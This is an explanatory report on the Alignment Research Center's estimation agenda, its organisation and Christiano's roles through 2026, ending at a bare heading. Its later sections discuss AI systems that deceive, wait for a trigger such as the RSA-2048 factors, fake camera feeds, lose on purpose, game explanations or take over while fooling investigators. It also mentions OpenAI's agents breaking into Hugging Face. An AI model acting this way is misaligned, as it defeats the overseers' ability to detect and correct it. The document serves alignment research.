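ARC's clearest success so far is with random networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), one of the simplest kinds of deep network. Each neuron applies a fixed function to a weighted sum of the previous layer's values. They mostly used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Given a particular set of random weights, their algorithm estimates the network's average output over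 random inputs without running the network.

The method, cumulant propagation, first appeared in ARC's 2022 paper on the presumption of independence. Cumulants are statistics that summarise how a set of random values behaves. The first-order ones are averages, and the second-order ones are variances and covariances. Those of third order and above measure departures from a bell curve. The simplest version tracks the averages and a single figure for the variance:

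1. Give every input an average of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. For each neuron in the next layer, work out the average of its weighted sum from the previous layer's averages. For the variance, multiply the previous layer's typical variance by the sum of the neuron's squared weights.
3. Treat the weighted sum as a bell curve, and calculate exactly what its average and variance would be after ReLU.
4. Average the new variances across the layer, then repeat steps 2 and 3 for the next layer.
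5. At the end, return the averages of the outputs.

A second-order version also tracks the covariance of every pair of neurons. A very small network with two inputs and two first-layer neurons shows the difference. One neuron has weights 0.6 and 0.8, and the other has 0.8 and 0.6. Each weighted sum has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so after ReLU each neuron has an average of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. A second-layer neuron then subtracts half the second neuron's value from the first's.

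| Calculation | Average before ReLU | Variance before ReLU | Average after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages and typical variance | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Also covariances | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| True values | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

The first-layer neurons nearly always rise and fall together, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the variation. The simplest version does not account for this cancellation, and the second-order version accounts for about three quarters of it.

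Neither estimate is good, because the network has only two neurons per layer. In a random network of width n, the covariance between two different neurons is typically around 1/√n, so the neglected terms shrink as the network gets wider. A neuron's variance, which is its covariance with itself, does not shrink, so Wu and colleagues calculate variances separately. When the highest order they track is odd, they also add one total from the next order up. Without these refinements, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider.

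If the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order K, its mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ. Wu and colleagues proved that, when the number of layers is fixed and the required accuracy is high enough, their best version needs only about 1/n as much computation as sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions rather than ReLU, but the experiments used ReLU and gave similar results for two other common activation functions.

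At width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and around 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling at the highest order tested, K = 4. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the algorithms' error is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, whereas sampling's error does not grow with depth. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and in running time the algorithms were often slower than sampling because ARC had not seriously tried to speed up the code.

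The advantage was greater for rare outputs. In one test, the researchers estimated how often a neuron in the last hidden layer would exceed a high threshold. For probabilities of about 1 in 570,000, the estimates were within 30% and used about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. That number of random runs would usually find no case. In ARC's earlier experiments on small language models, by contrast, the methods that searched for suitable inputs had beaten those that used only activations.

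Such an estimate changes smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can also lower it directly. Wu and colleagues did this to train a small network to imitate a larger random one. The method worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. ARC hopes to use similar training to reduce rare bad outputs.

But this would require estimates that stay accurate throughout a network's training. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be updating the estimator's advice after every training step. This is likely to be much harder, because training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and an algorithm that keeps only the low-order ones would miss them.

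ARC first tried this on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the output weights. By November 2025 it had worked out that the advice should contain a summary of the function the network computes. Turning the summary into an estimate means adding up an infinite series, which ARC could not yet do efficiently unless the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input.

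### Products of random conditions

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also looked for methods that work beyond neural networks. In its 2026 paper *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, ARC considers problems that involve averaging a product of many random factors. One such problem is counting the solutions to a random logic puzzle made of clauses such as "A or not B or C". Each factor is 1 if a proposed solution satisfies one clause and 0 if not, so the product is 1 only if the proposed solution satisfies every clause.

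Each clause rules out an eighth of the possible assignments of true and false. With 10 variables and 20 clauses, treating the clauses as independent gives an estimate of 2¹⁰ × (7/8)²⁰, or about 71 solutions. The actual number depends on how the clauses share variables. ARC's algorithm multiplies in one clause at a time and simplifies the result after each step to keep it from growing exponentially. It has no access to the clauses still to come, but it can use information about how they are chosen to keep what is most likely to affect the final count.

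The method roughly matches or beats sampling on this puzzle and on estimating the chance that a random point lies on the correct side of many random planes. It falls further behind sampling on estimating the permanents of random matrices of zeros and ones. These problems all resemble random networks rather than trained ones, so they don't test whether an algorithm can use an explanation.

### AlgZoo

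The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) shows how hard it is to estimate the behaviour of trained networks without sampling. It is a collection of small networks, with 8 to 1,408 parameters, that ARC trained on simple tasks. Most of ARC's effort went into networks that take a list of numbers and output the position of the second-largest.

| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | How well ARC could explain the accuracy |
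|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Fully, with far less computation than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less fully, with about as much computation as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Only in part, with no estimate that competes with sampling |

The smallest of these networks gives each position a score. For a list x₀, x₁, the difference between the scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that depend on which of six regions the list falls in. In four regions, knowing which of a₀ and a₁ is larger is enough to prove that the network answers correctly. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ are equal to within about 1 part in 2¹¹, so the network is wrong only when x₀ and x₁ are almost the same. The resulting error rate is about 1 in 2π × 2¹¹, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Random testing would have needed tens of thousands of runs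 to be as precise. But the number of regions can grow exponentially with the length of the list, so ARC could not simply repeat this for larger networks.

In the 432-parameter network, the researchers found neurons that approximately track the largest number so far with one position left out. This is useful because if leaving out a number lowers the maximum, that number was the largest, and the new maximum is the second-largest. They used this idea to build a network by hand that was 99% accurate, but it needed 22 neurons, and the trained network has only 16. Most of the 11 neurons they had not explained were densely connected, and the researchers had no good way to deal with the errors in their approximations.

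ARC would consider matching sampling on most of the larger AlgZoo networks a major breakthrough. By comparison, the random networks with four hidden layers that Wu and colleagues studied have more than 300,000 weights. The two results are not directly comparable, because the AlgZoo network reuses the same weights for every number in its list, and ARC expects such networks to be harder even when their weights are random. Still, the gap suggests that structure learned in training is a much bigger obstacle than size.

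### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In late May 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened the random-network problem to the public with a warm-up round for the contest described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. Contestants wrote programs that took a network's weights and estimated the average value of each neuron in its last layer. The competition platform AIcrowd, which ran the contest with ARC, scored each program by its squared error and gave a bonus for using less computation than the budget allowed. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, though ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid it.

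They could also have language models write the programs. ARC wanted to see how far AI systems could get on a core problem that now had a clear score. It warned that its tool for counting computation was easy to cheat, and said it would not allow cheating.

The first phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), an unofficial digest by a contestant, reports that many strong entries ran the networks on carefully spaced inputs instead of random ones, and skipped neurons that were almost never active.

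One team improved on ARC's approach by compressing the fourth-order cumulants into a few numbers. In the team's tests, this nearly halved the error of ARC's full fourth-order method with roughly 1/200 of the computation. The error was still about eight times that of a program using carefully spaced inputs.

For the second phase, the organisers made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep so that cumulant methods would be more competitive. This cut the ratio of depth to width from 1/8 to 1/64. If Wu and colleagues' conjecture about depth is right, the limit on a third-order method's error would be 8³ = 512 times smaller. The change therefore moved the contest towards networks on which ARC's method was already known to do well, and a win would not show what works best for deep, narrow ones. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026, with the winners due to be announced on 15 November.

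### Five ingredients

In June 2026 Winer described how this work might lead to a safe AI system, while stressing that he was not speaking for the whole organisation. His post was still the newest on the Alignment Research Center's blog in mid-November. In the plan, developers watch a model's training for new structure and turn that structure into advice for an estimator. They use the estimator to calculate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, then train the model to lower that figure. This needs five ingredients, the last of them optional:

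1. mechanistic estimators for a wide range of computations;
2. tools that detect structure as training adds it and turn it into advice;
3. a way to handle real-world inputs;
4. a mathematical definition of what the model should aim for;
5. mechanistic anomaly detection, to check that outputs look good for the right reasons.

Most of the progress has been on the first. On the second, Winer admitted that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial example, and said continued failure to find one would be a "huge red flag". His best guess was that advice should be some kind of compressed description. For instance, the game-playing network AlphaZero learned without any human games, so a short program containing the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed could recreate it. That program would take a very long time to run, so the advice might have to be a series of programs, each longer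 but faster than the one before.

ARC wants to follow a network's training because the workings of the finished network might be hidden. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation, the scrambling technique ARC cited in its prize contest, is possible. If a model's weights were scrambled in this way, studying them after training would be hopeless in the worst case. An algorithm that followed the training could record each piece of structure as it appeared.

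The advice would also have to include whatever facts the model learned. Suppose a model discovers that a chemical makes refrigerators work better but destroys the ozone layer. If the advice includes this, the estimator can count the damage when the model recommends the chemical. In 2016, Christiano had similarly wanted an overseer to know everything its agent knew about an action. If Winer is right that extracting all these facts from a finished model is infeasible, that would also limit any ELK reporter trained only after the predictor is complete.

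Real-world inputs raise a different problem, because studying a model's weights cannot show how often people ask it for help with homework. Winer accepts that developers have to learn such empirical regularities from samples. He considers this safe because nothing has optimised the outside world to fool the developers, unless someone has tampered with the data, whereas training may have optimised the model to fool them.

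Suppose that inputs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown average, which is actually 0, and that a model fails on any input above 4. A thousand sampled inputs would probably include no failures, but they would be enough to estimate the average to within about 0.03. From that, an estimator could calculate the failure rate, about 1 in 30,000, with a typical error of around 13%. The calculation relies on the inputs following a bell curve, and a small error in the shape of the tail could matter more than the error in the average. ARC had spent very little time on realistic versions of this problem, though Winer thought it had become a set of well-defined technical questions.

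He called the fourth ingredient the most neglected. He prefers to aim for an AI system that helps its user stay safe and learn about the world, and leaves hard questions to the user's future self. Such a system would have to make the world better in the user's eventual judgement, without manipulating that judgement.

Anomaly detection might also help distinguish a world that looks good because it is good from one that looks good because someone has hacked the cameras. An estimate of how often the SmartVault's camera will show a diamond cannot make that distinction. Winer thought that a working anomaly detector would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking. However, nobody had managed to state the idea as a precise mathematical conjecture, and he could not explain how it would work or name anyone at ARC who could. Many of his colleagues remained optimistic, but the idea was "mostly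 on the back burner" while ARC tried to understand why models perform well.

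## The Alignment Research Center as an organisation, 2021 to 2026

ARC has worked on this plan with very few people. It had two, Christiano and Mark Xu, at the time of the prize contest in early 2022. In September 2026 it listed five full-time researchers and one person in operations.

### Founding and early funding

Christiano founded ARC after leaving OpenAI, where he had led alignment research from 2017 to 2021. EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center* dates his announcement to 27 April 2021, about eight months before the ELK report appeared. According to METR's *Paul Christiano*, his work at OpenAI included leading the research on learning from human preferences, the method used to train a simulated robot to do a backflip. At ARC he worked on what to do when people can't tell whether the result is good, a problem this method leaves open.

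Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, gave ARC $265,000 for general support in March 2022, slightly less than the $274,000 ARC awarded in ELK prizes that year. In November Open Philanthropy recommended a further $1.25 million over two years, again for general support.

The FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, also gave ARC $1.25 million in 2022. FTX went bankrupt that November. In *Funding from FTX*, ARC wrote that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, whatever the law might decide, and promised to set it aside and return it. ARC called this an easy decision for itself because it had not yet spent most of the grant and other supporters were willing to fill the gap. It thought the question was harder for organisations that had already spent their FTX money on projects they would not otherwise have started. In 2024 ARC reported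 that it had returned the grant to the bankruptcy estate, minus legal and administrative costs.

Losing the FTX money does not seem to have changed ARC's research. ARC published both its paper on the presumption of independence and its plan for anomaly detection in the month FTX collapsed, and it kept looking for a formal definition of an explanation over the next two years.

### The evaluations team

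For a time ARC had a second team, ARC Evals, led by Beth Barnes, who had worked with Christiano on debate at OpenAI. It tested what models could do, especially things that might be dangerous, whereas ELK is about what a model knows. ARC Evals could test existing models, while the theory team was still trying to define its terms.

The evaluations team became a separate organisation called METR in late 2023. Barnes led it and Christiano remained head of ARC, according to Longterm Wiki's *Personnel*. Christiano served METR as a technical adviser and board member, but METR now says he is no longer affiliated.

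The split left the Alignment Research Center (ARC) with only its theoretical work. ARC still expects to combine theory with experiments in the long term, and perhaps to work with AI companies and on AI deployment policy. It plans to work only on theoretical problems until it grows enough to branch out or becomes more pessimistic about solving them.

### Christiano in government

Christiano joined the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, as its head of AI safety in 2024. NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* describes the job as designing and running tests of the most advanced AI models, mainly for abilities that could threaten national security. This work was closer to METR's than to ELK.

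According to Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026), Christiano also left Anthropic's oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, when he entered government. The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), where he was technical lead.

Jacob Hilton led ARC in Christiano's absence. He had worked with Christiano on backdoors and with Wilson Wu on rare outputs, and he wrote the October 2024 overview of ARC's research. ARC's agenda changed a good deal after that. In June 2026 Michael Winer of ARC wrote that much of what the organisation now considered central was missing both from Hilton's overview and from a later post on the agenda's obstacles. Winer said the change had taken about 15 months. According to him, the matching sampling principle had given ARC many concrete problems to work on, and progress on those had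 made the overall plan clearer, which led to more technical progress.

So the turn from ELK towards estimation came mostly while Christiano had another job. He still took some part in the research, though, and the Alignment Research Center names him as a collaborator, with Winer, Wu, Victor Lecomte and George Robinson, on work it published before his return.

### A visit in December 2025

*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* describes two weeks that a visitor with a background in statistical physics spent at ARC during this period. ARC works in Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley. The visitor was told that fifteen to twenty AI safety organisations, many of them very small, had desks there. Redwood Research, which turned the vault into a practical test for anomaly detectors, was one of the larger ones.

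ARC reminded one visitor of a university computer science group. Researchers had their own projects, met regularly to work through obstacles, published papers and gave talks. They spent much of the day arguing about combinatorics at a whiteboard.

The visitor had heard of ELK years earlier and thought it made sense as philosophy, but had never seen which experiments it implied for existing models. The problems ARC handed out in 2025 were "astonishingly concrete" by comparison, and somebody trained in physics could start on them within days. This was an advantage of the new agenda, because ARC wanted to hire people from outside AI safety. The drawback was that a visitor could work on these problems without addressing the question of how to get an honest answer out of a model.

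ARC usually hired people by inviting them to spend ten weeks as visiting researchers, then offering them permanent jobs if both sides were happy. It looked for people from computer science, mathematics and theoretical physics. Winer, who had invited the visitor, was then a postdoctoral physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and was affiliated with ARC. By September 2026 he was a full-time researcher at ARC.

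The others on the September list are Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Wu. The list does not include Xu, who co-wrote the ELK report, or Eric Neyman, who co-wrote the 2022 paper on the presumption of independence and later ARC's explanation of the matching sampling principle. Christiano is the only one of the 2022 paper's three authors still on the list.

### The return in 2026

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in the summer of 2026, and Hilton stayed as vice president of research. Christiano is also ARC's president and sits on its three-person board with Ben Hoskin and Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the 2018 paper on amplification.

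Christiano planned to work mainly on ARC's research for the next six months and expected the organisation to grow rapidly. ARC advertised for researchers, a chief of staff and an "automation lead", and planned another round of hiring for researchers within a few months. Christiano argued for starting immediately because, if current alignment methods failed, people would probably have only months or a few years to find a replacement, and would spend much of that time dealing with emergencies. He expected AI systems to help, but worried that their conceptual work might stay shallow.

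That worry suggests that ARC could automate its estimation work first, because the results can be scored clearly. Automation may take much longer to help with anomaly detection, which is the part of the plan closest to ELK but lacks a clear way to score results.

Christiano's return did not make that part central again either. He still believed that an explanation of why a model's outputs look good would help developers train it on the reasons behind them. But he acknowledged that ARC had done little work on this recently, because he expected finding explanations at all to be the main bottleneck. ARC still refers readers to the 2021 report for its broader agenda and its worst-case method.

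### A seat at OpenAI

On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, appointed Christiano to its board. He also joined the board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI, including at the company. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee.

Press reports confused some of Christiano's roles. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI新任董事会高官：人类正在失去对AI系统控制，后果严重* (2026) called him the current head of CAISI, but by then he was a part-time adviser there. In a footnote to the announcement of his return, he described himself as a special government employee for one day a week. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) said he was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, but he is only an observer on the company's board.

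| Organisation | Christiano's role from September 2026 | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | Executive director, president and board member | His main focus for six months from his return |
| CAISI | Senior technical adviser | One day a week, with no part in OpenAI matters or any model evaluations |
| OpenAI Foundation | Board member and member of the Safety and Security Committee | Full seat |
| OpenAI Group PBC (the company) | Observer on the board | No vote |

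In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and stressed that these were rough personal estimates. He was joining because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk substantially if it "rises to the occasion". He did not want anyone to take his appointment as an endorsement, and asked outsiders to judge AI developers by behaviour and results they could verify.

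Commenters on the LessWrong version of *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* disputed how much the committee can do. One quoted an agreement between OpenAI and California's attorney general that gives the committee the authority to halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Another objected that most of the danger comes from training a model and using it inside the company, before any release. Commenters also doubted whether this formal power would hold up in practice.

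### Objections to combining the roles

The most obvious concern is a conflict of interest. Ifeng (凤凰网) pointed out that Christiano was keeping his government post while joining the board of a company whose models he had been responsible for testing, and reported that the US government had not formally responded. The OpenAI Foundation had already announced that, as a government adviser, he would take no part in anything concerning OpenAI or in any model evaluations. This deals with the direct conflict, but it also removes him from the work the government originally hired him to do.

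Financial News raised the broader worry that AI companies recruit officials and academics to influence regulation. It listed several other examples, including a former White House adviser who joined OpenAI in July. Recusal does little to address this worry, which is about where experienced people go to work and whose interests they come to share. The article acknowledged that Christiano's appointment might also strengthen safety at OpenAI.

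Some of the sharpest criticism came from within AI safety. One commenter on LessWrong resigned over the appointment from Constellation, the shared office where ARC works. The commenter, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, argued that OpenAI had a history of drawing safety researchers into behaving with less integrity, and that Christiano was in effect agreeing not to speak frankly about AI companies. They left Constellation because they saw Christiano as the biggest influence on its strategy. Another participant doubted that he still had such influence, because he had largely stopped commenting in public around the time he joined the government. This participant thought it reasonable for some people to work inside powerful institutions and say less in public, as long as others stayed independent.

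Readers also asked Christiano whether he had signed an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2021, and why he had never mentioned it. He confirmed that he had signed the company's standard agreement and had not addressed it publicly. He added that he had no OpenAI shares when he joined NIST and still had none. The person who had raised the agreement as a reason to doubt that he would speak out when necessary found his explanation fairly reasonable.

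Some evidence has since emerged on whether the board seat would keep him quiet. In November 2026 Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, interviewed him for the Dwarkesh Podcast, introducing him as the head of ARC and noting that he spoke as a private citizen. Christiano argued that AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect them from theft. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported that he said intruders with very little skill had recently got inside both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. He also put the risk of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10% than to 1%, higher than his September estimate. He is very unlikely to have said this if he had agreed to say nothing awkward about OpenAI. But he did not report what the board thought or where anyone at the companies stood on a pause, so the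 interview does not show what he has achieved inside OpenAI.

In *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, Wilkins (2026) argued that Christiano's seat on OpenAI's board undermined warnings like these. Wilkins asked why Christiano was not doing everything possible to stop OpenAI's products if he believed they could wipe out humanity.

These objections concern OpenAI and the government rather than ELK. The more immediate problem for ARC's research is probably that Christiano has less time for it. He is one of only five full-time researchers, and he now divides his attention between leading ARC, advising the government and overseeing safety at OpenAI, while ARC tries to hire quickly. METR, the other organisation that grew out of ARC, stayed separate from OpenAI. In August 2026, a month before Christiano joined the board, METR published its independent investigation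 of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

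## How researchers judge the agenda in 2026

The most detailed criticism of ARC's plan comes from David Matolcsi, who worked on it as a researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical that it could succeed. ARC supported him in writing three posts about the obstacles and recommends them on its website. Matolcsi warned that he might have misunderstood parts of the plan. He had volunteered soon after joining to explain it to the public, but never managed to describe it in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Xu.

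By his account, people at ARC usually gave the ambitious version of the plan a 10–20% chance of success, while he put it at about 0%. He knew this might sound overconfident, but with so much at stake, he felt that any higher number would have obliged him to stay. He compared ARC to a team building a bridge across the Atlantic. Some people were laying bricks in Liverpool by studying tiny networks, while others were laying the road in New York by developing a theory of how to use explanations that nobody yet had.

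### Facts that have no explanation

Matolcsi worried most about empirical regularities, such as "Obama" following "Barack". Nothing inside the network explains them, so ARC would have to take them as given. If developers are allowed to do that, they might also accept "the model behaves nicely whenever we ask it to" as another regularity, and a deceptive model would pass.

In 2025 ARC planned to avoid drawing a line between the two by having an algorithm with a limited budget look for explanations, guided by a loss that rewarded the most important ones. Matolcsi doubted that anyone could write such a loss. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. By most standards, an explanation that derives both facts from gravity is better than one that lists them. The algorithm might therefore use up its budget rediscovering Newton's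 theory, which the model never learned, before it reached the part of the model that was planning a deception.

A defender of the plan replied that gradient descent already copes with this kind of choice. Without being told to, a network memorises Obama's name but looks for a common rule behind falling apples and falling pears, because both lower the loss. A well-designed loss for explanations might work in the same way. The counterargument was that a network learns what helps it predict, whereas an explanation has to cover a scheme that may contribute nothing to the model's performance, without wasting effort on everything else that contributes nothing.

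Christiano gave a bolder answer after he returned to ARC in 2026, saying that ARC no longer takes any purely computational fact as given. It was once willing to treat "a queen is worth nine pawns" as a brute fact about a chess program. In retrospect this worried him, because ARC might treat "the model tells the truth" the same way. ARC now wants to calculate how much losing the queen lowers the program's chance of beating a given opponent, more accurately than playing out games would.

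He argued that this also removes the need to choose what to explain. ARC's earlier estimator, G(X | π), used an argument π about one particular quantity X. ARC now imagines a family of estimators,

Gₘ(X | π),

where m is the computing budget. For a random network, π can be empty. For a trained network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes that a single π of about the same size would be enough to answer typical questions about the network. A very specific question, one that takes n bits to pick out, might need another n bits of advice. π describes only the structure that training put into the network. The endless unstructured details stay out of it, and the estimates capture more of them as m grows.

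ARC's approach still relies on brute facts, but only about the data, such as the fact that typing a sum into a calculator gives the right answer. ARC would learn these facts from samples, looking for the simplest ones that let it derive the model's performance. "Obama" following "Barack" is a simple fact that takes up very few of a model's parameters. "This model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that prefers simple facts should not adopt it. Christiano acknowledged that ARC still has to decide which facts about the data to learn. He proposes learning everything that helps predict the model's loss, which should include anything the model could have learned from the data.

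This position is clearer than the one Matolcsi criticised, and easier to refute, because ARC can no longer excuse a failure by calling the unexplained part a brute fact. It is also much more demanding, since ARC now has to explain everything that training put into a chess network, and it cannot yet explain a network with 432 parameters. Christiano agreed that the changes made the agenda look much more ambitious, and thought they moved the difficulty to its earlier steps.

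Matolcsi also doubted ARC's no-coincidence principle, because some surprising facts seem to have no short explanation. His most worrying example was the Hadamard conjecture, that for every size divisible by four, a square grid can be filled with +1s and −1s so that any two rows match in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but ARC could not find a simple argument for it. ARC therefore had to believe that either the conjecture was false or everyone had missed the explanation. Christiano remained confident. In *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), published that August, he called it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations.

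### Explanations that rely on somebody's goals

People often explain events by pointing to someone's job. For example, a shop has food on its shelves because the staff are competent and their job is to stock them. Matolcsi thought that explanations of what an AI system achieves in the world would need similar steps, but such steps could be disastrous in the SmartVault. "The cameras show a diamond because a competent AI system wants them to" is true whether the system guards the diamond or fakes the footage. The same problem arises if the SmartVault hires people or builds another AI system to do the work.

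Christiano agreed that the builder of the other AI system would be uncertain whether that system was aligned, as would the people who relied on the builder. ARC hopes to offer a method for the current kind of AI, which automated researchers could then use as human researchers would. It does not promise that an aligned system will solve alignment for the systems it builds. The 2021 report had left open a similar case, in which the predictor trains an inner model, so this part of the worst case remains unsolved.

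### False alarms

Christiano and Xu both accepted that a detector might raise an alarm when the SmartVault defends the diamond in a new way. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (Matolcsi, 2025) gives the example of a swarm of nanobots that shoots down a robber's swarm.

Matolcsi feared that even an unfamiliar drill would set off the alarm, while his colleagues expected that only something stranger would. He was not sure this was a real disagreement, because nobody had an algorithm that could settle it. Later experiments by Keenan and colleagues give his worry some support, since their detector also flagged images that were merely unfamiliar.

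ARC's proposed remedy relies on tampering being fragile. Suppose the vault has two cameras, and developers can use the predictor to see the result of carrying out only some of the SmartVault's planned actions. If the plan involves no tampering, skipping half of it might leave the door unlocked, so that both cameras show an empty pedestal. If the plan is to steal the diamond and fake both camera feeds, skipping half of it might leave only one camera showing a diamond. Developers could treat that disagreement as a sign of tampering.

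Matolcsi liked the idea but saw several ways it could fail. A plan with 30 actions has about a billion possible subsets, though he thought an efficient search could probably handle them. A harder case is a SmartVault that pays someone to fake both cameras, because hiring that person is a single action that can't be split into parts. ARC's answer seemed to be to remove parts of the explanation instead, such as "the hired person fakes the second camera". He never understood how this would work for an honest plan, whose explanation might include "gravity is constant".

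The robber might also try to fake the cameras. An honest SmartVault would then have to defend both cameras, and omitting half of its actions could leave one unprotected. The cameras would then disagree, and the honest plan would look like tampering. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution when Matolcsi wrote.

Matolcsi also shared the worry Filan had raised with Xu that a definition of "the usual reason" broad enough to avoid false alarms might cover a deceptive attack. A deceptively aligned model attacks for the same reason it behaved well in training, which is to gain power.

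Matolcsi also doubted that having a slow model that developers already trust would help much. For example, a fast chess network and a program that searches every possible continuation may often choose the same move. He could not imagine matching the network's activations to parts of the program's search, so he did not see how an algorithm would detect that the network had started to lose on purpose. He still had more hope for anomaly detection than for estimating rare events, because work on anomaly detection might at least produce some useful techniques.

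### Estimates lost in the noise

Low probability estimation is supposed to reveal a model that is waiting for a signal to attack. *Low Probability Estimation* (Matolcsi, 2025) discusses a hard case, an old example of Christiano's in which a model behaves well until it reads the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Developers cannot put those factors in a test because nobody knows them. They could include random guesses, but a random number of the right length would be one of the two factors only about once in 10³⁰⁸ tries. Even a perfect estimate of the chance of an attack would therefore be so small that training the model to lower it would change almost nothing, and the model could still attack once someone factored the number. ARC thought it would need more sophisticated methods for such cases, but had not proposed any.

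ARC hopes to estimate the chances of some rare events by multiplying the chances of independent conditions. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* compares this to the risk assessments engineers make for nuclear plants and aircraft. Matolcsi pointed out that the conditions may be connected in the real world in ways that a model's weights do not reveal. For example, extremely untrue prompts may also tend to be extremely unkind, and a test sample may contain too few of either to show the connection.

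Matolcsi mainly doubted that the method could work at all on a real language model. He imagined giving ChatGPT ten random words and trying to estimate how often it would write at least 100 words ending in "I want to kill you". A story could reach that ending in a huge number of unlikely ways, and he saw no way to add up their probabilities. He counted Wu and Hilton's experiment as a negative result for ARC's methods. ARC has since done much better at estimating the probability of rare outputs from random networks, but those networks don't contain plans triggered by a signal.

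ARC's usual reply was that an estimate only has to take account of what the model itself knows. Matolcsi spent a year trying to work out what this meant. One interpretation was about what gradient descent "knows", which he admitted he could not explain. The other was simpler. A scheming model has some idea of how likely its signal is to appear, and developers would like to extract that probability. But he saw no real difference between this and getting a model to reveal what colour it believes a ball to be, so in his view the attempt to avoid ELK had led back to it.

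### Pointing to the diamond

A reader raised the same issue in the comments on *Returning to ARC*, asking what an explanation of a chess program would look like. Christiano replied that it would never contain the statement that the program was not trying to win. But if developers asked for an estimate of the program's chance of winning, the estimate would be lower in games where it was not trying, because the explanation would include whatever normally made trying effective.

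Developers could similarly ask for the chance that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated an incident. The estimate should jump when a model begins an attempt to take over, even if nobody can tell which of its calculations amount to "trying". This fails if the model could take over while also fooling the investigators. Developers might then ask what they would find if they shut down all the AI systems and investigated at the most damning moment. Christiano thought good answers to such questions would provide most of what people want, but considered the approach "far from bulletproof".

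A takeover that fools every investigation poses the same problem as the theft with perfect footage, on a larger scale. Even a perfectly accurate estimator of what investigators would find would miss the takeover, just as a human simulator would miss the theft. To overcome this limitation, developers would have to refer to the hidden cause of their observations. Christiano wants to define the presence of a diamond as the property that causes certain regularities in the observations. He has ideas about why this should work, but called them "far from a complete story".

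Another commenter thought that even the best explanation of a model's computation might not reveal what matters for alignment. For example, whether an employee acted as a manager intended depends on what the manager asked for and why, whether the manager was mistaken, how the action affected others, and whether the employee could have checked first. An explanation of the employee's brain would not settle this. Similarly, a complete account of a model's weights would not determine which differences in its behaviour count as manipulation and which as justified departures from instructions. The commenter accepted that explanations could help with narrower questions, such as whether a system accessed data it should not have or took an irreversible action without asking.

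This is a strong objection to the idea that explanations alone would produce a system that does what people want. Winer had already called choosing what to aim for the most neglected part of the plan, and ARC expects it to be years before it can test techniques for doing so. The objection has less force against narrow ELK, which covers only questions with an unambiguous answer. Whether a diamond is still in the vault, for example, does not depend on anyone's intentions. But someone still has to connect the word "diamond" to the right part of the computation, which was the difficulty in 2021.

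Another worry was that a model might learn to game the explanations, as models now game tests of their behaviour. Christiano replied that a loss based on behaviour cannot distinguish a good model from one that only acts well on the training examples, whereas a loss based on explanations could include what the model would do in situations that developers cannot stage. He would still check any such method against a model trying to defeat it. A loss based on explanations would be a real advance on the penalties in the 2021 report, but ARC does not have one yet.

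The new programme still includes the core of ELK as a step, which ARC has postponed. Explanations might make this step easier by showing which processes in the model lead to the diamond on the screen, but they would not by themselves identify which of those processes involves a real diamond.

### The odds in August 2026

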